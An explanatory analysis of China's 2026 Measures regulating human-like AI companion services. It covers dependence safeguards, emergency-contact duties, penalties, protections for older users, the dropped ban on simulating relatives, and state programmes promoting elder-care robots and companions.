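The prescribed response to dependence is weak. 段 and colleagues argue that people are much less likely to become dependent once they clearly know they are talking to a machine, but they cite no evidence. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, tells 钟 that as the conversations continue, children may stop caring whether they are talking to a machine and care more about getting a response. If that is also true of adults, the pop-up will give dependent users information they already have.

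The duties are much heavier at the top of the scale. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide or self-harm. The final article requires help and intervention but doesn't say that a person must provide them. An automated response is far cheaper for a provider with millions of users and may be faster at night, but the provider could then leave the first response to the same system that failed to calm the user.

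Lawyers differ on whether a provider that detects a danger of this kind must always contact the guardian or emergency contact. 段 and colleagues say that it does so "when necessary" (必要时). The Japanese translation and Latham & Watkins treat the contact as mandatory, which seems the better reading of Article 13.

A mandatory call can go wrong, though, if the relative an older man names as his emergency contact is the person taking his money, and the article provides no alternative. A provider also has to monitor intimate conversations to notice any of these dangers, while Article 13 requires it to protect privacy. Xin thinks the proper limits of such intervention still need to be worked out. "Major" financial loss is also undefined, and losing 5,000 yuan matters much more to a retired farmer than to a retired banker.

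### When the provider is at fault

Supervision becomes stricter if a provider neglects its duties. Under Article 27, provincial offices of the CAC review the assessment reports in writing every year and check the facts. If a provider has not carried out an assessment as the Measures require, the office must order it to redo the assessment by a deadline and may inspect its premises if necessary.

Article 26 adds an annual check of the provider's algorithm filing. Since 9 November 2026, providers have filed through a single online system that also handles generative AI, deep synthesis and blockchain services. The CAC announced the system in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The system saves providers some separate registrations, but the underlying duties remain.

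Under Article 29, officials can summon a provider's legal representative or another head if they find a relatively large security risk or an incident has occurred. The provider must then correct the problem. Article 24 also requires a provider that discovers a major security risk in its own service to respond without waiting for officials, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records.

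Article 30's own penalties, which fill the gaps left by other laws, rise in three steps:

1. The authorities warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the violation. They can also make it suspend new registrations or other related services.
2. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop providing the service concerned and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000).
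3. If the violation endangered people's life or health and actually caused harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

A provider that promptly corrects an ordinary violation may therefore pay no fine under the Measures, but other laws allow much larger fines. The Personal Information Protection Law sets fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, which could include a companion company's misuse of its users' conversations.

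### App stores and the sandbox

Article 25 makes app stores responsible for part of the supervision. They must check whether a companion app has the necessary security assessment and filing. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it.

App stores may well be the most effective check on small providers. A provincial office might not notice an app with 300 users, but its developer still needs a store to distribute it. The check works less well for products distributed in other ways. A companion built into a speaker or robot at the factory may never pass through an app store, and many products for older people are built this way.

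The sandbox in Article 28 is voluntary. The CAC and other departments are to guide the building of a security service platform, and the state encourages providers to connect to it to develop and test their technology. 董 and 汪 see this as a controlled space for trial and error that narrows the gap between what companies and regulators know about the companies' products.

In finance, where sandboxes became popular, they often let companies try products on real customers under relaxed rules. Article 28, however, does not excuse a provider from the assessment or protect it from penalties if a test goes badly. It also sets no conditions for entry. As written, it describes a testing facility more than a regulatory exception, which makes it less attractive to companies but safer for users.

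Other testing services suggest what such a platform might do. A certification centre in Shanghai opened one for generative AI in September 2026, as 上海经信委 (2026) reports in *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台*. It looks for illegal content, bias and factual errors, checks AI labels, detects deepfakes and audits code. None of these functions measures emotional dependence, which would take weeks of conversation with the same person.

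China's existing AI sandboxes are also local. 中金在线's *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026), a commentary on a financial website, says that admission in one place does not count elsewhere in China. A national platform could solve that problem if regulators everywhere accepted its results, but Article 28 does not require them to.

### One app, from launch to fraud

Suppose a small company in Hangzhou makes a companion app for older people called Evening Tea. Its main character is a retired schoolteacher who remembers what users say and asks about their gardens.

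When it launches, with 8,000 users in the first month, the company needs a security assessment despite its size, and sends the report to the CAC's Zhejiang office. It also files its algorithm. The 2022 rules allow ten working days after a service starts, but the app store has to check the filing, so the company would be wise to file earlier. It must also set up an ethics review. 段 and colleagues note that small companies can use an outside service centre for that.

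Each user registers with an age and an emergency contact. The app identifies the schoolteacher as AI, gives the two-hour reminder, lets users leave easily and handles their complaints. Article 15 also requires guidance and risk warnings for older users. Article 14 makes no exception for apps meant for older people, so the app also needs a minor mode, which would matter if a grandson borrowed the phone.

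When the company reaches 100,000 monthly users, it carries out another assessment. It can now report real hours of use, ages and complaints, and say whether it has corrected earlier problems. Suppose the records show that 3,000 people talk to the schoolteacher for more than four hours a day. The company has to cover hours of use in its report, but no item requires it to decide whether those people are dependent. If they show signs of dependence, they should already be getting the pop-ups required by Article 18, and passing the threshold gives them no new protection.

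The company now adds voice cloning, so that a daughter can record her voice and the schoolteacher can speak to her father in it. Because this function is new, it needs an assessment before release, and would need one even if the app still had only 8,000 users. The company must also update its algorithm filing if the details have changed.

The deep synthesis rules apply to the cloned voice too. The company must prompt anyone who uploads a voice to inform the person it belongs to and get their separate consent. A son who secretly uploads a recording of his sister does not have that consent. According to 段 and colleagues, the CAC's draft rules on virtual humans, published in April 2026, would add more detailed requirements on permission to use a person's voice and on imitating the dead.

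Mr Zhou, aged 74, tells the AI schoolteacher that an "investment adviser" he met online wants him to transfer 300,000 yuan tomorrow. He sounds cheerful, so a system that looks only for distress would miss the fraud. Article 13 requires the company to identify risks to users promptly. Now that it has learned of a major loss about to happen, reminding Mr Zhou that the schoolteacher is AI would not be enough. The company must step in, for example by warning him and offering to connect him to the police anti-fraud line, and must promptly reach his emergency contact.

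If criminals turn out to be using the cloning feature to imitate users' relatives, the company's product has a major security risk. Article 24 would then require the company to restrict or suspend the feature and keep the records, and officials could summon the company's head.

Suppose instead that the company notices the planned transfer and does nothing. The draft had listed anti-fraud measures among the management systems a provider must set up (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026)), but Article 9 of the final text leaves them out. The failure would still breach Article 13. If no other law covered it, the company would probably receive a warning and an order to improve. It could be fined only if it refused to improve or the case was serious. The fine would be at most 100,000 yuan, a third of Mr Zhou's loss, because the higher range applies only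 to harm to life or health.

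## How are older users protected, and what was dropped from the draft?

Evening Tea's voice-cloning feature, which speaks to a father in his daughter's voice, would probably have been illegal under the draft. Article 13 of the CAC's draft barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or people in a "specific relationship" with the user. The final Measures contain no such ban for older users. Article 15, the only article devoted to older users, instead requires providers to guide them in healthy use of the service, warn them prominently of safety risks, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and safeguard their legal rights.

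The regulators moved the ban on virtual relatives from older users to minors. The draft had no rule on virtual relatives for minors, and it let providers offer them emotional companionship if a guardian explicitly agreed. The final text bans virtual relatives for everyone under 18 and has no rule on them for adults.

### The two texts compared

These are the main changes that affect older users, with the final text as シティユーワ法律事務所 translates it:

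| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an emergency contact | Providers guide older users to name one, and require contact details from minors and older users at registration | Providers ask every user for an age and a guardian or emergency contact |
| Alerting that contact | When an older user's life, health or property is in danger, or any user states an intention of suicide or self-harm | When any user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows an extreme threat to life or health |
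| Virtual relatives | The ban covers older users | The ban covers minors |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation once the user states the intention | The provider intervenes with help, which need not come from a human |
| Two hours of continuous use | A pop-up advises the user to pause | A message or pop-up advises the user to watch the time |
| Pop-up stating that AI generates the replies | At first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence | At signs of dependence |
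| Guidance on healthy use | No specific duty toward older users | Article 15 |

The regulators moved emergency contacts into a general clause, which protects younger adults more and older adults slightly less. Under the draft, a provider that noticed a threat to a 40-year-old's savings had to offer calming words and professional help, but it did not have to call anyone. Now it must reach the emergency contact if the loss is major. That threshold is higher than the draft's for a 75-year-old, because draft Article 13 applied to any danger to an older user's property, so a 3,000-yuan swindle might have been enough to require a call.

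The draft also required providers to give older users in danger a route to psychological help or emergency rescue. The final text has only a general duty to provide suitable help.

Other safeguards became looser for all users. Draft Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene against addiction. The final text requires them to be able to warn of dependence and to show a pop-up when they notice it, but it doesn't require them to assess each user. This change reduces the monitoring of intimate conversations, which is a gain, but it also makes providers less likely to notice when someone has slowly stopped seeing friends.

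The two-hour reminder changed less than it appears to in the table. The new wording is milder than the draft's, but it makes clear that the reminder repeats every two hours, which the draft did not.

The final rules dropped the draft's requirement for a pop-up notice at login, a change that may matter more to people with failing memories. Someone who forgets overnight that they are talking to a machine would have been reminded when they logged in the next morning. Providers must still take effective measures to make clear that the user is talking to AI, and a login notice would be a sensible way to do so.

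One deletion from the draft probably helps older users. Draft Article 23 required a provider that found a major safety hazard involving a user to restrict, suspend or end that person's service and report to the authorities. Read literally, it could have cut off a widow in crisis from her AI companion. Article 24 of the final text concerns hazards in the service rather than hazards involving a user.

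Some English-language accounts still describe only the draft. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) came out on 16 April, six days after the final text, but it covers the draft, including the ban on simulated relatives.

### What Article 15 asks of a provider

The four duties in Article 15 are hard to test. The article sets no number of hours for "healthy" use and does not list the risks that a provider must display. A company could arguably comply by showing a page of large print at registration and a short video about scams. The duty to safeguard legal rights adds little, since older people already have those rights.

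The duty to respond promptly is the most useful of the four, because an inspector can check it by sending a question and timing the answer. But the article does not require a human to answer, and an older user who can't find the right menu would get far more help from a person on the phone than from another chatbot.

段 and colleagues describe the approach to older users as "encouragement plus constraint". But most of the constraint comes from Article 8's ban on emotional manipulation, which protects younger adults in the same way.

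Zhang Li, the law professor, wants a higher standard of protection for older people as well as minors. In the interview with 法治日报, Zhang argues that companies should not exploit users' age or illness to get unreasonable purchases or property transfers from them. Zhang also wants companion robots to have protective settings for older people from the design stage, alongside a mode for minors. Zhang says advertisements should not promise to "replace family affection" or "cure loneliness", because companies cannot prove such claims and customers may believe them.

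The final Measures require no special settings for older users. Minors have their own mode, and 钟 found that some platforms now also lock them out from 22:00 to 06:00. Few people would want that curfew for a healthy 68-year-old. A spending limit that users could set alone or with a son or daughter would be much easier to defend.

The Measures set no age at which a user counts as old. China's law on the rights of older people uses 60, and a cautious provider would probably do the same. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors under Article 14, but have no matching duty to identify older users.

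Providers will often know that a user is older, because Article 12 makes them ask for the user's age. Apps that require a Chinese identity number also get the date of birth it contains. But this information can be wrong for shared devices. If a 45-year-old woman buys a speaker, registers it in her own name and puts it in her father's flat, the provider's records show a middle-aged customer, so the father may never see the guidance that Article 15 requires.

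A duty to identify older people would require providers to guess age from voices, habits and conversations, and they would learn a good deal about users' health in the process. That much intrusion is hard to justify for the sake of some risk warnings. It would make more sense if it led to a real restriction, as it does for minors.

### Why did the regulators drop the ban?

The published explanations of the final text give no reason for dropping the ban, so any account of the motive is inference. 新华网's report, published the day the Measures took effect, describes their aims without mentioning the ban. Latham & Watkins and 段 and colleagues set out the rules for older users but do not discuss the change.

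One likely reason is that the ban conflicted with the promotion of companion AI. Article 6 of the draft encouraged companionship for older people, but Article 13 forbade one of its most obvious forms. Li Qiangzhi, an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote the explanation that accompanied the draft. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Li cited the AI Plus programme's call for faster development of companion AI and spoke of building a "warmer" intelligent society. A company might respond to that call by building a virtual grandson.

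The list of signatories fits this explanation. The planning commission and the industry ministry, which both promote industry, signed the final text with the CAC but not the draft. This doesn't prove that either asked for the change.

The regulators may also have decided that the matter belonged in the CAC's draft rules on virtual humans, which came out shortly before the Measures. 段 and colleagues explain that the Measures govern how an algorithm interacts with people, while the draft rules govern whose identity it takes on. Copying a real daughter or a dead husband is largely a question of identity. But the draft rules would not obviously cover an invented grandson who resembles no real person, so this can only be part of the explanation.

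A third possibility is that the ban was dropped because it was too hard to apply. The draft did not define a "specific relationship", which might have included a neighbour, an old classmate or a former boss. Users can also write their own characters, and a provider may not know that "Xiaomei, a nurse from Ningbo" is somebody's sister. But the ban for minors raises many of the same difficulties, and the regulators adopted it anyway, so these difficulties probably mattered less to them than developing the industry.

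### The dispute over virtual relatives

One argument for a ban is that users can mistake an AI for someone they know or recognise. 段 and colleagues argue that once an AI has a convincing face, voice and manner, users feel they are dealing with a particular person, such as a celebrity or a dead relative, rather than a tool. That makes confusion and dependence much more likely. Zhang treats the boundary between human and machine as an ethical minimum that providers may not deliberately blur. A service that copies a user's son comes close to doing so.

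Labels, the usual answer to this problem, correct the false belief that a chatbot is a real person. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Liu Xiaochun recommends reminding users who confuse virtual and real relationships: "This is a machine, not a real person." But a mother who listens to an imitation of her dead son may already know that he is dead and want to hear him anyway. Whether she needs protection then depends on how the conversations affect her, which a label does not show.

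Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, gives a reason to treat older people more like children. Wang tells Xinhua that both groups are more prone to emotional attachment to AI, even if they do not use it most, because it is always available, patient and compliant. A virtual relative also draws on love the user already felt for the real person. But Xinhua gives no figures for Wang's claim, and people who become attached easily may still be able to make their own decisions.

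Fraud is a more practical worry, and 段 and colleagues list telecom fraud among the dangers of convincing virtual people. Criminals could misuse a companion service that clones relatives' voices. The service might also get an older woman used to hearing her son's voice from a device when he isn't there, making her less suspicious when a stranger rings with the same voice. But the draft's ban applied only to providers of companion services, so it would not have affected a gang that cloned a voice with other software. The rules on consent for cloned voices also already cover part of the problem.

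Dementia makes the argument from deception much stronger. 董 and 汪 see possible cognitive decline and exposure to emotional manipulation as the reasons for Article 15, though they do not discuss dementia itself. A man with dementia might read and understand the label, then ten minutes later take the voice for the real person and ask when she is coming home. But a familiar voice might also calm him when nothing else does, and his family and doctor can judge that better than a regulator can. The draft left no room for their judgment because it applied the same ban to every older user, most of whom do not have dementia.

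It is harder to generalize about grief. An AI that answers in a dead wife's voice might keep her husband from accepting the loss, or he might use it as other people use old letters and photographs. 段 and colleagues mention dead relatives only in connection with mistaken identity and related risks, not mourning. The drafters may not have had mourning in mind either, since their ban covered living relatives as well as dead ones.

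The main objection to the draft's ban is that older people are adults. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan compares the draft with the laws of New York and California. Xin finds that the American approach lets users decide the form and limits of an artificial relationship and leaves them to bear the consequences, with intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft treated users as vulnerable and tried to protect their place in a network of real relationships. By that description, dropping the ban brought the Chinese rules for older people somewhat closer to the American ones.

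Geopolitechs raises a related concern that a parent might have a 16-year-old's entire chat history deleted when the virtual companion was the teenager's only outlet for years of stress. If that loss should count for a 16-year-old, it should surely count more for a competent woman of 70, who can sell her flat or remarry without anyone's permission.

Defenders of a ban can answer that the choice is not entirely free when a company profits from making the companion hard to give up. Xin, speaking to Legal Affairs Reference, leaves the system to work out in practice how to balance autonomy and necessary protection.

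The industry's interests are also a reason not to impose a ban. 董 and 汪 give them weight, but put safety first where the two cannot be reconciled. Their proposed definition of human-like AI services lists the simulation of relatives, teachers and colleagues as a type to regulate rather than prohibit. Regulators could then require a provider to restrict or switch off a dangerous function without closing the whole service.

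That is a better solution than the draft's ban, which applied equally to a lively 61-year-old and a confused 90-year-old, but the final Measures do not adopt it. They do not require a trial period, a conversation with a family member, or a check on how the user is coping after a month, any of which would have been a middle ground between a complete ban and the ordinary rules for adults.

### Age or mental condition

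董 and 汪 object to sorting vulnerable users by age alone. Age is a poor guide to vulnerability. Article 15 covers a 65-year-old retired engineer who understands language models well, but not a 52-year-old woman with early dementia. 董 and 汪 point to Vietnam's AI law, which protects people without legal capacity as well as children, older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities.

They propose two additions to the Measures. One would amend Article 13 to make providers collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details when minors, older people, or users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems register. This would change little, since Article 12 already makes providers ask every user for such details.

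The other addition, a new clause after Article 15, would go further. Providers would have to guide users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems to name a contact, and would need that contact's consent before offering emotional companionship. Yet 董 and 汪 insist that the contact should only receive warnings and help the user make decisions, not control access to the service. These positions conflict because a contact could block access by refusing consent.

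The risk test proposed by 董 and 汪 has a similar difficulty. If medical documents and the provider's own assessment disagreed, the more cautious result would prevail. A grieving man whose doctor considers him well could be classed as high-risk because he talks to his AI companion late at night. 董 and 汪 say the result should normally change the service he gets rather than exclude him from it, but to appeal, he would have to argue about his state of mind with the company that sells him the service.

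Mental condition is still a better basis than age for deciding who should have a virtual relative. It would let the engineer decide for himself and give the woman of 52 some protection. The difficulty is finding someone other than the provider to assess it. A family doctor or community health centre would be a more natural choice, but the proposal names neither as an independent assessor.

### A widower asks for his wife

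Mr Chen is 76, and his wife died last spring. He has two hundred of her voice messages on his phone, and he asks a companion app to build an AI that speaks like her.

Under the draft, the app would have had to refuse. China's Civil Code counts spouses as relatives, and even if death had legally ended the marriage, his wife would still be someone with a specific relationship to him. His daughter's agreement on his behalf would not have changed this, because the ban had no exception for consent.

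Draft Article 13 banned simulating an older user's relatives, which could mean only copying real relatives or also playing invented ones. Geopolitechs takes the broader view in its summary, which describes a ban on simulating family relationships. King & Wood Mallesons writes of simulated interactions with the user's relatives or specific acquaintances, which sounds more like real people. On the narrower reading, the app could not have imitated the wife Mr Chen missed, but it could have offered him a virtual wife with a different name and voice.

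Under the final Measures, the app may accept his request. It would have the same duties as Evening Tea, including a security assessment if imitating the dead is a new function.

The deep synthesis rules require the consent of the person whose voice a user uploads, and his wife can no longer give it. The draft rules on virtual humans would also require a visible label throughout. The Civil Code already lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take action over an infringement of that person's name or likeness. If his daughter finds the imitation unbearable, she and her father could end up on opposite sides of a legal dispute.

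If the app goes ahead, Mr Chen may be spending most evenings with the voice after some months. If he showed signs of dependence, he would see a pop-up reminding him that the voice is an AI, which he has known since he uploaded the messages.

One night he tells the voice that he wants to die and be with her. The draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation. The final text requires the provider to intervene with help and promptly contact his daughter, whom he named at registration, but it does not require the AI to stop speaking as his wife while it tries to calm him.

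## How does the state promote companionship for older people and the other encouraged uses?

Article 6 of the Measures encourages providers to expand into cultural dissemination, childcare, companionship for older people, and support for specific groups. A company that builds Mr Chen an AI with his wife's voice is doing roughly what the article encourages. The article offers no money, licence or exemption for doing so, and a company that makes a virtual grandson must submit the same security assessment to the CAC as one that makes a virtual girlfriend.

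The resources for promoting these uses come from policies on ageing, robots and AI in general. Most of the resources go to machines that lift, wash or monitor people, and companionship is often an extra function of a safety device.

### Article 6 before and after

The draft encouraged providers to work in cultural dissemination and companionship for older people "on the premise of fully demonstrating safety and reliability", in Geopolitechs' translation. The final text replaces that condition with a call for "orderly" expansion and adds childcare and support for specific groups to the encouraged uses. The regulators also changed the chapter's title from "Service Standards" to one that lists promotion before regulation.

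Losing the condition that providers demonstrate safety matters less than it first appears. The draft never explained to whom they should demonstrate it or what would count as a demonstration. The condition also applied only to the state's encouragement, so a company that ignored it would have lost that encouragement but still needed a security assessment at launch, as it does now.

But the condition did require evidence of safety before expansion. A district official asked to buy 500 talking robots could have cited Article 6 and requested proof that they were safe. "Orderly" gives that official a much weaker basis for asking, since in Chinese policy documents it often means little more than at a pace the authorities can manage.

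The final article also opens with a new promise of state support. As シティユーワ法律事務所 translates it, the support covers independent innovation in algorithms, frameworks and chips, research on human-like AI, the writing of standards, and applied research on electronic signatures and authentication. The 2023 generative AI rules contain a very similar line about algorithms, frameworks and chips, so that part is general industrial policy and has little bearing on companionship for older people. The support for standards is more relevant, because providers still lack an official test for emotional interaction.

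Official encouragement can bring financial benefits in Chinese law. For example, the government keeps a catalogue of industries in which it encourages foreign investment, and investors in those industries can generally import equipment for their own use free of customs duty. In 2025 it added the manufacture of products for older people to the catalogue, according to 民政部、全国老龄办. Article 6 carries no such benefit, but local officials who want to fund a companion product can now cite a national rule to support it.

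### From the 2017 AI plan to AI Plus

The state wanted machines that respond to feelings well before chatbots could do it convincingly. 董 and 汪 quote the 2017 national AI plan as calling for smart assistants that interact emotionally with people and understand their needs accurately.

In January 2024 the General Office of the State Council added a policy for the "silver economy", which covers goods and services for older people and for those preparing for old age. The office wanted companies to develop smart products, including ones for psychological comfort and for health management and monitoring. Shanghai cites this policy as one basis for its local catalogue of recommended products, which begins with a digital hearing aid. Under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于公布《上海市智慧健康养老产品及服务推广目录（2024年版）》的通知* (2025), listed products get priority for special funds, and the city recommends them to buyers.

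AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy and society, was more direct. Its founding opinions of August 2025 call for faster development of "companion-type" native applications, meaning products built around AI from the start. They also call for AI to play a larger part in comforting people and keeping them company, in elder care, childcare and help for disabled people, and to strengthen the spread of culture. The four uses in Article 6 follow these passages closely, which suggests that the regulators took their additions to the draft from AI Plus.

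The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets much broader numerical targets. Adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A phone with a built-in assistant would presumably count, so China could meet both targets without providing company to any additional lonely people. The document sets no separate target or budget for companion products.

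National policies do prompt local governments to act. Haidian, the Beijing district with many of the city's universities and AI companies, cites AI Plus at the start of its draft plan for AI in elder care, *海淀区“人工智能+养老”三年行动计划（2026-2028年）*. The district would create three pilot communities a year. The plan lists three research themes: emotional companionship and mental health, health monitoring, and nursing and rehabilitation. Older people would help to test the results. The district would "actively apply" for public funds and try to attract private investors, but the plan doesn't say how much money it needs or would spend.

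### The robot pilots

The most detailed programme is a set of pilots for elder-care robots. The industry ministry and the Ministry of Civil Affairs launched it on 26 May 2025 with *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, a notice covering 2025 to 2027.

A robot maker applies jointly with organisations that would use its product, such as care homes, through their province. Applications were due by 10 July 2025. Experts chosen by the two ministries select the projects. The teams then have two years to improve their robots and test them with real users for at least six months. At the end, experts check the paperwork, run technical tests and make spot visits.

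An annex to the notice suggests 28 specific uses and leaves room for others. It treats "emotional companionship" as a category of its own, which makes it possible to see how much of the programme concerns company and how much concerns physical care:

| Setting | Minimum trial | Uses listed as emotional companionship | Other uses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 200 households and 200 devices | 2: conversation and company; daily reminders | 13, including lifting, toileting, bathing, feeding and fall alarms |
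| Community | 20 communities and 20 devices | 1: social life on virtual-reality platforms | 6, including bathing, memory training and emergency response |
| Care home | 20 homes and 20 devices | None | 6, including moving residents, rehabilitation and meal delivery |

Only three of the 28 uses are classed as companionship, and one of those consists of reminders to take medicine, eat, dress and sleep, which most people would call assistance. The care-home list has no companionship category, but companion robots appear under group care, where they could organise games and entertainment.

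In the notice's entry on conversation, the ministries say they want robots that understand dialect, chat in a personal way, read the newspaper aloud, recreate scenes from the past and connect older people to their children by video. They also want robotic pets that respond to touch and listen patiently. The same entry therefore promotes both contact with real people and relationships with machines.

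Its safety rules are fairly strict for an industrial programme. Applicants must obtain any compulsory certificates, employ safety staff during the trial and write a report every two months. A project loses its place if it has a safety accident or leaves a serious hazard uncorrected. Applicants must plan for risks including electrical faults, mechanical defects, battery problems, flaws in how people and machines interact, and data privacy. The list doesn't mention emotional dependence, though an assessor might count it as a flaw in interaction if they read that category broadly.

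The application form covers the expected number of devices and users, the failure rate, user satisfaction and the number of standards written. These are sensible measures for a robot that lifts people out of bed but poor ones for a companion, because a person who has become dependent on a companion may be extremely satisfied with it. The form does not cover whether users feel less lonely or see their friends more often.

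The programme has no fixed budget. The two ministries promise to support good projects with "relevant policies and resources", and encourage provinces to help with funding. The government's ageing report for 2025 mentions the pilots in one sentence and gives no results. The programme's two years start when the ministries settle the list of projects, so results from the whole programme are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

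### What the money buys

Chinese governments at all levels spent about 120 billion yuan (about US$17.7 billion) on care services and welfare for older people in 2025, including more than 30 billion yuan from the central budget, according to the Ministry of Civil Affairs and the National Office on Ageing (民政部、全国老龄办). The totals do not show how much went to AI, but the largest programmes have little to do with companionship.

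Since 1 January 2026, older people who have difficulty looking after themselves can receive electronic vouchers worth up to 800 yuan (about US$114) a month for a year. The vouchers help pay for services such as meals and bathing, at home or in an institution, as Xinhua's *China introduces national subsidy for elderly care services* (2026) reports. A separate subsidy for adapting homes led to sales of 7.21 million age-friendly products in 2025. That figure counts a handrail the same as a smart device, so it doesn't measure demand for AI companions.

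The central bank has also set up a relending facility of 500 billion yuan (about US$74 billion) for consumer services and elder care. It lends to commercial banks at low interest rates, and they lend to businesses. Companies that run care homes could benefit, and perhaps robot makers too, but they would have to repay the loans. Because the facility covers consumer services and elder care in general, the 500 billion yuan should not be counted as support for AI companions.

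Research grants are much smaller and easier to trace. Shanghai's science commission awarded 33.98 million yuan (about US$5 million) to 15 elder-care projects in August 2025, an average of about 2.3 million yuan each. 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于上海市2025年度科技产业高质量发展计划“养老科技支撑”项目立项的通知* (2025) lists the projects, which run until August 2028. They include a stair-climbing robot, a bathing machine, soft exoskeletons and a wheelchair that responds to brain signals. None has companionship in its title. The closest is probably a robot that assesses people with cognitive impairment and offers exercises or other help.

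National research funding follows a similar pattern. A project under the state's main research and development programme is building a two-armed nursing robot, which passed its mid-term inspection at a Beijing care home in August 2026. According to 光明网's *敬老院来了个“新护工” 护理机器人完成“期中考”* (2026), the robot opened doors, turned on lights, fetched objects, tidied a table, watered flowers and responded to a simulated call for help. The team plans to demonstrate it in at least ten care institutions. The robot takes spoken instructions, but companionship is not its main purpose.

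Beijing pays companies when a new robot goes into real use for the first time. The city's guide for applicants, *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*, sets the reward at up to 500,000 yuan (about US$74,000) for a product and up to 1 million yuan for a combination of several, with a limit of 2 million yuan per company each year. The product needs an outside test report, and neither the maker nor the user may own more than 20% of the other, which stops a company from collecting the reward by selling to a closely linked firm. The program covers humanoid, medical, service and logistics robots, among others. A companion robot might qualify, but a companion app would not, even if it provided the same companionship for much less money.

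Most of the programmes share that bias towards hardware. This is understandable, since officials can count and inspect robots, and China has a large industry that makes them. But most of the specific risks the Measures address come from a system's words, which are much the same whether it runs on a phone or in a robot.

### The plans of 2026

Three more national policies appeared in 2026, before most of the pilots could have finished. In January, eight government departments presented measures to help elder-care businesses. The departments want local senior centres and care platforms to display, rent and sell products for older people. At the press conference, the industry ministry promised to prioritise humanoid robots, health monitors and rehabilitation aids, according to Asia News Network's *China's elderly care economy to get a boost* (2026).

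Later that month the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued opinions on technology in its own field, which came closer to addressing companionship. According to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Civil Affairs* (2026), they include equipment for psychological comfort and for helping older people take part in society. Comfort is again one item among many, in a list that ranges from nursing and disability prevention to emergency rescue.

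The newest plan dates from 9 November 2026. The planning commission and the civil affairs, health and education authorities wrote it to build up services for the "old and young", and the State Council approved it. The plan encourages AI agents, service robots, wearable devices and exoskeletons "suited to elder-care settings", and supports using or displaying them in care homes and communities.

By 2030, 73% of beds in care homes should be nursing beds, and community care facilities should reach 70% coverage. There is no equivalent target for robots or AI companions. 程 (2026), in *不追人形网红，养老机器人要走务实路线*, a commentary in the Beijing News, approves of this restraint. 程 notes that the planners did not specify what form the machines should take, and asks whether, in a few years, a night nurse will have a device that she is willing to switch on every day. Willing daily use is a better test than the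 number of robots delivered, but a test for companions should also cover what happens when users can't bring themselves to turn them off.

In October, the planning commission and five other bodies had already taken a more practical step by naming 136 flagship projects in which companies can try new technologies in real settings. The state broadcaster's report on the announcement, *一键呼叫、助餐助浴、康复机器人 老人最期盼的居家养老这样落地* (央视新闻, 2026), shows a care robot that offers emotional companionship, manages medicines and patrols for accidents. If it detects a fall, it drives to the person, opens a video call and alerts a call centre.

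A device like this makes it hard to say how much the state spends on companionship, because a city that buys it for the fall alarm also pays for the conversation feature. The person at home may go years without using the alarm but talk to the robot every day.

### Cities and care homes as customers

Some local schemes are already far larger than the ministries' pilots require. On Yuexiu Road in Tianjin, 30% of more than 22,000 older residents have a desktop care robot, according to China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026). That is about 6,600 people, or 33 times the minimum required for a home robot trial.

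However, the Tianjin robot is mainly a way to order services. A resident asks for lunch, and the system passes the order to a community canteen. Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, supplies the language model, and a local care company, Zhongmin Jukang, runs the service. Zhongmin Jukang's chairman claims that each care worker can now support 120 to 150 people, compared with 20 to 30 before. That would be a large gain if the quality of care stayed the same, but the figure comes from the company that sells the service, and it measures care coordination rather than companionship.

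Gulou district in Nanjing offers a small companion robot through a time bank, where volunteers earn hours of help that they can use later. A donor supplies the robots, and the volunteers use them for free. The robot chats and has an emergency button that alerts a care service. A 70-year-old volunteer told 紫牛新闻 (*从试点到进家还有多远？*, 2026) that he valued the button most.

In Hangzhou, 30 households have had two devices at home since early August 2026, one mainly for conversation and one that plays chess, in an experiment led by Tsinghua University and the company Runze. 张 and 陈 (2026) report in *陪伴之外，智能体将改变什么* that the organisers plan to reach 300 to 500 households across China and follow them for three years, and that participants may keep the devices afterwards. The experiment is one of the few schemes with companionship as a main aim, and it is smaller than almost all the others.

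Beijing's southern technology zone uses a contest to bring makers and buyers together. More than 100 companies entered over 200 products in 2026, and nearly 40 reached the August final, which was held in a working retirement community. The organisers then published nearly 100 requests from hospitals, care homes and community centres. Companies that win bids to meet these requests get free on-site testing and help with subsidies and investors, according to 北京青年报's *互动陪伴机器人有望成为可靠“养老搭子”* (2026).

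The zone also opened a care station equipped with robots in March. By early August it had received more than 4,000 visits, taken over 600 bookings for physical therapy and sold more than 200 products. It also served over 400 meals a day. These figures show that people use the station, many of them for meals, but not whether the robots affected anyone's life at home.

### Standards for machines

The state also promotes care robots by helping the industry agree on how to build and test them. The 2025 pilots encourage makers and care homes to write standards for safety, reliability, ease of use and cost. In 2026 came a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and other AI with a physical body, with topics ranging from components to ethics. 段 and colleagues see the framework mainly as a response to physical dangers, such as a robot bumping into someone or failing to stop.

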